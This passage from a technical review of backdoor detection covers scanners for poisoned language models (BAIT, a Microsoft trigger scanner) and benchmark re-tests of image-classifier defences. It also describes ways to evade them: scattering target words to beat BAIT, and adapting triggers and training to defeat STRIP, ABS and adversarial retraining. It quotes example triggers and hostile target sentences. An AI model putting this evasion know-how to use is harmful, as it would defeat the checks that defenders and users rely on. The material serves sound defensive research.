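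One score measured how well the submitted phrases produced the target texts, and entrants could do well on it. The other, recall, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the phrases matched the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the best recall as about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guessing, which scores above zero because some words match by chance.

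Maloyan and colleagues call the other working phrases unintended triggers. Both scores come from the poisoned model alone, so they can't show whether an unintended trigger would also work on a clean model.

In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues poisoned a few hundred models, many of them with a backdoor that switches off refusals. Here too, a gradient-guided search found phrases that switched off refusals but never the planted trigger. A score that also used second-order information about the model's weights recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

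When they tested single tokens, the planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many others. They conclude that the poisoning had made the models easier to mislead in general. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off backdoored models, and attributes this to the backdoor. General damage from the poisoning could also explain this. Testing the same words on an unpoisoned copy of the model, and on a copy fine-tuned on clean data, would help distinguish these explanations.

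Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for, because countless phrases reliably change what even a clean model does. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes a model answer in Spanish.

### BAIT: searching for the target first

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's target text and ignores the trigger. Applying trigger inversion directly would require searching for a trigger for every possible target, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ targets of seven tokens. Searching for the trigger and target together failed. On one model, four search methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target.

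BAIT relies on a side effect of poisoning. A model that has learned to output a fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned the sentence itself. Given its first word, the model tends to complete it even without the trigger. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the t-th target token after the earlier ones, over all training prompts. Under certain assumptions, Shen and colleagues derive the approximate bound

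Q(t) ≳ ρ α^(2t/m) / [ ρ α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ρ)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

Here ρ is the poisoned share of the training data, m is the length of the target and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The average probability of the full correct answer is α on poisoned examples and β on clean ones. Because |V| is large, the second term in the denominator is negligible and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m), regardless of ρ. With 1% of the data poisoned, α = 0.8 and m = 10, every token after the first has a probability of at least 0.78.

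The scan works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary as the possible first word of a target, and append it to 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it. If a few compete, look one step further ahead. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this first word.
4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, and average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a score.
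5. Repeat for every first word, and flag the model if the highest score exceeds 0.9.

Looking ahead helps BAIT when the target begins with common words. One target began "We have kidnapped you". Across the 20 prompts, the model gave "are" a probability of 26% after "We", and "have" only 17%. BAIT still chose "have" because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 99%, while the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 17%.

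Shen and colleagues scanned 153 models with BAIT. Judging from the published precision and recall, it missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model in the main comparison of 122. It made no errors on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters. It also recovered the exact target from two of three commercial models poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and most of the target from the third. This required only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, not the weights.

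An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter words from the target through ordinary answers, so that those words no longer predict one another. This lowered BAIT's score below 0.9 only when the attacker altered 40% of the training examples, which also reduced the quality of the model's normal answers by about a third. It may be easier to evade BAIT with a backdoor that has no fixed target or trigger phrase. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the length of the input, and BAIT flagged neither the models with these backdoors nor their clean counterparts.

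BAIT recovers a backdoor's target output rather than its trigger, so there is no trigger phrase to try on an unpoisoned model. It has to distinguish a planted target from any other sentence that the model completes regardless of the prompt. In one case the recovered target was "Sorry, I can't help you with that", which many clean assistants also say. The clean model scored 0.567 and the poisoned one 0.944, so the score separated them. But a famous quotation or a standard licence text might also score highly in a clean model.

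### Extracting triggers from the model's memory

Researchers at Microsoft recover the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included, when the input contains only the marker that opens a user's turn. Their scanner needs the weights but no examples of the trigger:

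1. Give the model this marker and collect 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
2. Find the pieces of text that recur most often in these outputs.
3. Cut them into short candidates and put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Rank the candidates by how little attention the model pays to them while processing the rest of the prompt, how predictable its output becomes, and how far the output departs from the normal one.
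4. Test the ten best candidates on further prompts, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The third step reflects how a backdoored model typically responds to its trigger. If the model has learned to give one fixed answer, the rest of the prompt hardly matters, so the model processes the trigger almost separately from it and the output becomes nearly certain.

The tests covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat a hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and flagged none of the clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code after a trigger, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of them.

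Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of the fixed-output models. The table gives the detection rates they report.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

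BAIT did worse here than in its original tests. It often chose sentences that scored higher than the true target, which is the risk with memorised text. The comparison isn't exact, because the BAIT percentages don't match any whole number of detections among 6 or 12 models. They do match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may include one additional model.

The scanner can succeed with only part of a trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Souly and colleagues found that models ignored similar-looking phrases, which seems to conflict with this result, but they tested different phrases and trained their models differently. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports another test, on a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, in which related phrases such as "you are now deployed"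 didn't activate the backdoor. Part of a trigger may therefore activate a backdoor even when phrases with a similar meaning don't.

The fixed-output models that Microsoft poisoned were easy cases in that half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model that has seen 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens may reproduce them much less readily. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also reports that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

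### Planted triggers and ordinary phrases

The Microsoft scanner's last step compares the same model's behaviour with and without a phrase. The scanner doesn't directly test whether a working phrase was planted, and an ordinary phrase can also change behaviour. In a clean Llama 2 model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers to different questions so similar that the model came close to the threshold for a backdoor.

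In one of the models trained to write insecure code, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger. It more than doubled the rate of insecure code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate version of the trigger. But the fragment might also lead any model towards insecure code. Running it on the unpoisoned original model would show whether it does. The results from the 13 clean models don't show which explanation is right, because the published false-alarm test measured whether answers were similar, not whether they contained insecure code.

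A model's internal activity may provide better evidence. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from ordinary translation prompts almost perfectly, although both lead to text in another language. The features that detected the trigger didn't always control the response, and finding them required prompts containing the known trigger.

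## Surveys and large re-tests of backdoor defences

Most results so far come from papers that introduce a defence and compare it with a few older ones. Each defence's developers choose their own attacks, datasets and settings, so results from different papers are hard to compare. A few teams have tested many defences under the same conditions, and the rankings they found on small images often didn't hold on larger ones.

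### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security. Over 73% of the papers tested their defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used the full ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. The survey's conclusion gives 73% as the share that used only those two small datasets, but this is probably a mistake, since most papers used three datasets.

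About 5% of the papers reported the defence's running time. More than half did not report clean accuracy, which is needed because a defence can stop any backdoor by ruining the network. The five attacks that the papers used most often all date from 2021 or earlier.

About 58% of the surveyed papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. These figures don't fit the survey's introduction, which describes tests against such attackers as almost absent.

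These counts describe how researchers test defences, not how well the defences work. A defence that nobody has tried on ImageNet may still do well there.

### Sixteen defences under the same conditions

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data and left every defence at its default settings.

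The paper covers 16 defences, as its abstract states. Its list of contributions gives 15, and its table of defences has 15 rows, but I-BAU and BAN share one of them. Thirteen of the defences repair a network, protect its training, or screen data and inputs. The other three (Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN) look for backdoored networks.

We learn little from testing a defence against an attack that fails even without the defence. The next table gives attack success on undefended networks, averaged over the four architectures.

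| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100.0% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Blended picture | 100.0% | 59.3% | 88.1% |
| WaNet (warping) | 77.5% | 43.2% | 53.5% |
| AdvDoor (UAP trigger) | 4.0% | 98.7% | 0.03% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.1% | 68.7% | 0.9% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked on MNIST or ImageNet, so their low success rates there don't show that any defence stopped them. Narcissus may have done poorly on ImageNet partly because a clean-label attacker can poison only the target class, which is about 0.1% of the data.

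AdvDoor's failure is more surprising, because its attacker could change labels and poisoned up to 20% of the data. A network would normally learn even an arbitrary trigger from that much poisoned data. The trigger may have been too faint, or the implementation may have been faulty.

The next table shows average results for eight of the defences with 5% of the training data poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks included in these averages succeeded roughly three quarters of the time on both datasets.

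| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K | Attack success, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB (plants a defensive backdoor) | 62.2% | 22.0% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| NAD (repairs by distillation) | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace (replaces part of the network) | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
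| MetaSift (selects clean training data) | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| BadExpert (screens inputs) | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Scale-Up (screens inputs) | 61.2% | 78.0% | 19.0% | 87.1% |
| Spectral Signatures (filters training data) | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |

MetaSift was among the worst defences on CIFAR-100 but easily the best on ImageNet, where it kept its accuracy on all four architectures. PDB and NAD had the best results on both MNIST and CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet PDB didn't finish within ten hours and NAD destroyed the network. The ranking was more stable among the weak defences. BadExpert, Scale-Up and Spectral Signatures left most backdoors working on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

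NAD's 50.0% attack success rate on ImageNet probably has nothing to do with a backdoor, because the rate was the same when Abad and colleagues poisoned no data. A network that gives every picture the same label gets 0.1% accuracy, and if that label is the target class in half of the runs, the average success rate is 50%.

Results also depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the vision transformer.

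Abad and colleagues measured how well a defence carries over between datasets by calculating the average distance of its attack success rates from their mean. For example, rates of 10%, 20% and 60% have a mean of 30% and an average distance of 20 points. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored close to zero, which is the best possible score. But the first two lost most of their accuracy on ImageNet, and PDB had no result there. A defence that let every attack succeed 95% of the time would also score zero, so the score is of little use without the attack success rates and clean accuracy.

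### AdvDoor against BadNets

On CIFAR-100, AdvDoor and BadNets were equally successful without a defence, so their effects on clean accuracy can be compared fairly. AdvDoor kept clean accuracy within about one point of an unpoisoned network's on all four architectures, while BadNets lowered it by more than eight points on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. This fits Wang and Zhao's explanation that a network has to change less to learn AdvDoor's trigger.

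The three detectors found both attacks on different architectures but missed Narcissus. Zhang, Ding and colleagues had found AdvDoor much harder to detect than a patch, but with other detectors. Abad and colleagues describe ten poisoned networks and no clean ones in the newer trial, so it provides no false-alarm rate.

The averages suggest that AdvDoor was harder for repairs to remove. PDB reduced attack success to at most 1% on simple triggers such as patches, yet its average with 0.5% of the data poisoned was 34.3%. If that average weights all five attacks equally, their success rates add up to about 171 points. WaNet and Narcissus averaged 43% and 69% without any defence and should be no more successful at the lowest poisoning rate, so together they contribute at most 112 points. BadNets contributes at most one, which leaves at least 58 points for AdvDoor and the remaining attack combined.

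AdvDoor and the blended picture must therefore account for about 58 points together. Without a defence, the blended picture succeeded only 59% of the time on average across all poisoning rates, and probably much less often at the lowest rate, so most of those points likely come from AdvDoor.

If AdvDoor did survive, PDB may have failed to remove the backdoor, or it may have removed the backdoor but left a UAP that works on any network. The published baselines don't include the trigger's success on unpoisoned networks, so they aren't enough to tell which happened.

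### TrojanZoo and optimised triggers

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had earlier tested 12 defences against eight attacks, mainly on CIFAR-10. In the final version of 2022, each result is an average over ten backdoored networks. The attacks include BadNets, TrojanNN and IMC, which comes from *A Tale of Evil Twins* and optimises the trigger and network jointly. IMC is useful here because its trigger, like AdvDoor's, is optimised to mislead a network.

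| Measure | BadNets | TrojanNN | IMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without a defence | 93.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| After fine-pruning | 10.4% | 13.4% | 73.1% |
| After adversarial retraining | 10.1% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Triggered pictures that STRIP detects, with 5% false alarms | 7% | 13% | 99% |
| Neural Cleanse outlier score (above 2 is suspicious) | 3.08 | 2.69 | 1.66 |

Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate and then trains the network further. It worked well against BadNets and poorly against IMC, which uses all the neurons. STRIP mixes each incoming picture with clean ones and looks for predictions that stay unusually certain. It caught hardly any BadNets triggers but almost every IMC trigger, because IMC triggers dominate the mixture. An optimised trigger can therefore be harder for one defence to counter and easier for another, so adding more optimised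 triggers to a test changes how the defences rank.

Adversarial retraining was the most reliable of these repairs, leaving attack success at about chance level for ten classes. But it lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 11 points, while fine-pruning lowered it by less than half a point.

Pang and colleagues concluded that most defences run quickly on practical datasets. In their tests, Neural Cleanse took about half an hour per network, and adversarial retraining took almost five hours. The ImageNet runs by Abad and colleagues, some of which needed over 300 GB of memory, show that this isn't true of every defence on larger datasets.

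### Attackers who adapt

Pang and colleagues also changed IMC to evade four defences:

- For a defence that cleans each picture with an autoencoder, the attacker trains a similar autoencoder and optimises the trigger on pictures that have passed through it.
- For adversarial retraining, the attacker trains the backdoored network adversarially from the start. It is then already robust, so further adversarial training changes it little.
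- For STRIP, the attacker adds faded versions of the trigger to pictures with their correct labels. The network learns to ignore a faded trigger, so mixing in a clean picture switches the backdoor off and the predictions look normal.
- For ABS, a detector that looks for neurons with an abnormal influence on one class, the attacker adds the detector's own objective to the training loss.

The adapted attack did better than the original in every case. With a 6-by-6-pixel trigger, it lowered STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 points. The result for adversarial retraining matters most, since that defence had looked the strongest against attackers who didn't know about it. But the adapted attacker controls the whole training process. Someone who can only add poisoned pictures to another person's dataset can't change the loss or choose adversarial training.

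Combining defences may make it harder for attackers to adapt. The 2020 preprint of *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues) reports that ABS still flagged a network adapted to evade STRIP, but it flagged all ten classes when only one was the target. In another test, Neural Cleanse judged a network clean after a repair, but ABS then found small working patterns for every class. The final version leaves out both tests, so they are weak evidence.

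An attacker may also be able to reactivate a backdoor after a repair. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* found that the original backdoors remained in networks repaired with existing methods, even though the attack success rate had fallen. A low success rate for the original trigger therefore doesn't prove that the repair removed the backdoor.

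### Newer benchmarks

The largest common test is *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which has grown to 20 attacks and 32 defences. Abad and colleagues criticise it for covering only 12 defences, but that figure is out of date. The 2024 version has 11,492 evaluations across four datasets, four architectures and five poisoning rates. Testing every attack against every defence in every setting would take 51,200 evaluations, so the benchmark covers a little over a fifth of the combinations.

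Wu and colleagues publish the code, a leaderboard and the trained networks, so a developer can test a new defence without repeating the earlier work. But AdvDoor isn't among the 20 attacks, so a comparison under the shared threat model would have to add it.

Benchmarks for other settings have found problems that probably affect image classifiers too. *BackFed* covers federated learning, in which many participants train one network together. Its code review found that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their reported performance. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how the attacker plants the backdoor, because high detection accuracy on standard benchmarks may not carry over to real-world backdoors.

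### What surveys and re-tests can't show

Even large re-tests cover only a small sample of defences. Abad and colleagues tested 16 of the 183 defences they reviewed, choosing only those with working public code. Wu and colleagues left out methods that were difficult to implement or reproduce. The results may not represent the field, and it isn't obvious whether they make the field look better or worse than it is.

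Another limit is that Abad and colleagues used default settings, which they considered the fairest option, though they acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defences. MetaSift's poor result on CIFAR-100 could reflect a weakness of the method or a setting that nobody had adjusted for that dataset. Careful tuning would help tell these apart, but it would also favour defences whose developers put in more effort.

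An average across attacks also depends on which attacks it includes. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, STRIP detected an average of 10% of triggers from BadNets and TrojanNN, but 95% from IMC and Latent Backdoor. Neither average predicts how well STRIP would detect a different attack.

### A protocol for comparing defences

A comparison that covers both UAPs and backdoors needs at least six attacks on each dataset:

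1. A targeted UAP on an unpoisoned network.
2. The same UAP planted as a backdoor trigger, as in AdvDoor.
3. An arbitrary faint trigger with the same budget that has almost no effect on unpoisoned networks.
4. A BadNets patch.
5. A clean-label attack.
6. An attack that optimises trigger and network together, such as IMC.

The first three share a budget, so a tester can separate the effect of the pattern from what the poisoning adds. The last three cover attacks that a small budget would exclude. If a backdoor attack doesn't work on the undefended network, the tester should repair it or leave it out.

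**Control networks.** The tester should measure every trigger on an unpoisoned network and a poisoned one, each with and without the defence. Suppose a defence lowers the success of two triggers from 98% to 68%:

| Network | UAP trigger | White square |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned, no defence | 68% | 1% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 98% | 98% |
| Poisoned, with defence | 68% | 68% |

For the UAP, the defence has removed about as much vulnerability as the poisoning added, and unpoisoned networks also have the vulnerability that remains. For the white square, most of the backdoor remains. Testing the defence on an unpoisoned network shows how it affects a user who was never attacked.

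Tests of repairs need another control, a poisoned network that receives the same amount of ordinary training on clean pictures. In one test by Pang and colleagues, fine-tuning the whole network reduced the success rate of a faint BadNets patch from 72.4% to 30.4%. A repair that includes fine-tuning should therefore be judged by how much it improves on this control.

Each result should include clean accuracy, attack success on pictures from outside the target class, and accuracy on pictures with the trigger, which can stay low after a repair. Results for detectors should also include the false-alarm rate and whether the detector identified the right class. For faint patterns, a certified minimum accuracy is worth adding. Every comparison should include running time and memory use, measured on the same hardware.

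Testers should try each defence against two attackers, one who doesn't know about the defence and one who knows the method and its settings. They should also report whether the attacker controls only the data or the whole training process. They have to design the adaptive attack separately for each defence, since an attack adapted to STRIP is a poor test of fine-pruning.

**Datasets and settings.** A comparison needs at least one small dataset and one large one, with a convolutional network and a vision transformer tested on each. Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for all defences or putting the same effort into tuning each one.

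When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied a lot for more than half of them. If attack success has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between runs, the difference in average attack success between two defences is uncertain by about 14 points either way with ten independent runs per defence, and by about 8 points with 30. Testing both defences on the same poisoned networks usually reduces this uncertainty further.

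Ten runs are therefore a reasonable minimum for finding large differences. They are too few to show that a defence's false-alarm rate is below 5%, which requires testing at least 59 clean networks without a false alarm.

The protocol tests each defence on six attacks, two datasets and two architectures, with ten runs of each combination. That makes 240 runs per defence, not counting the controls and adaptive attacks. The experiments of Abad and colleagues took about an hour and a half each on average, and at that rate 240 runs would take about 15 days of computing. A shared collection of poisoned and clean networks would save much of the computing needed to prepare the tests, although defences that act during training would still have to train their own.
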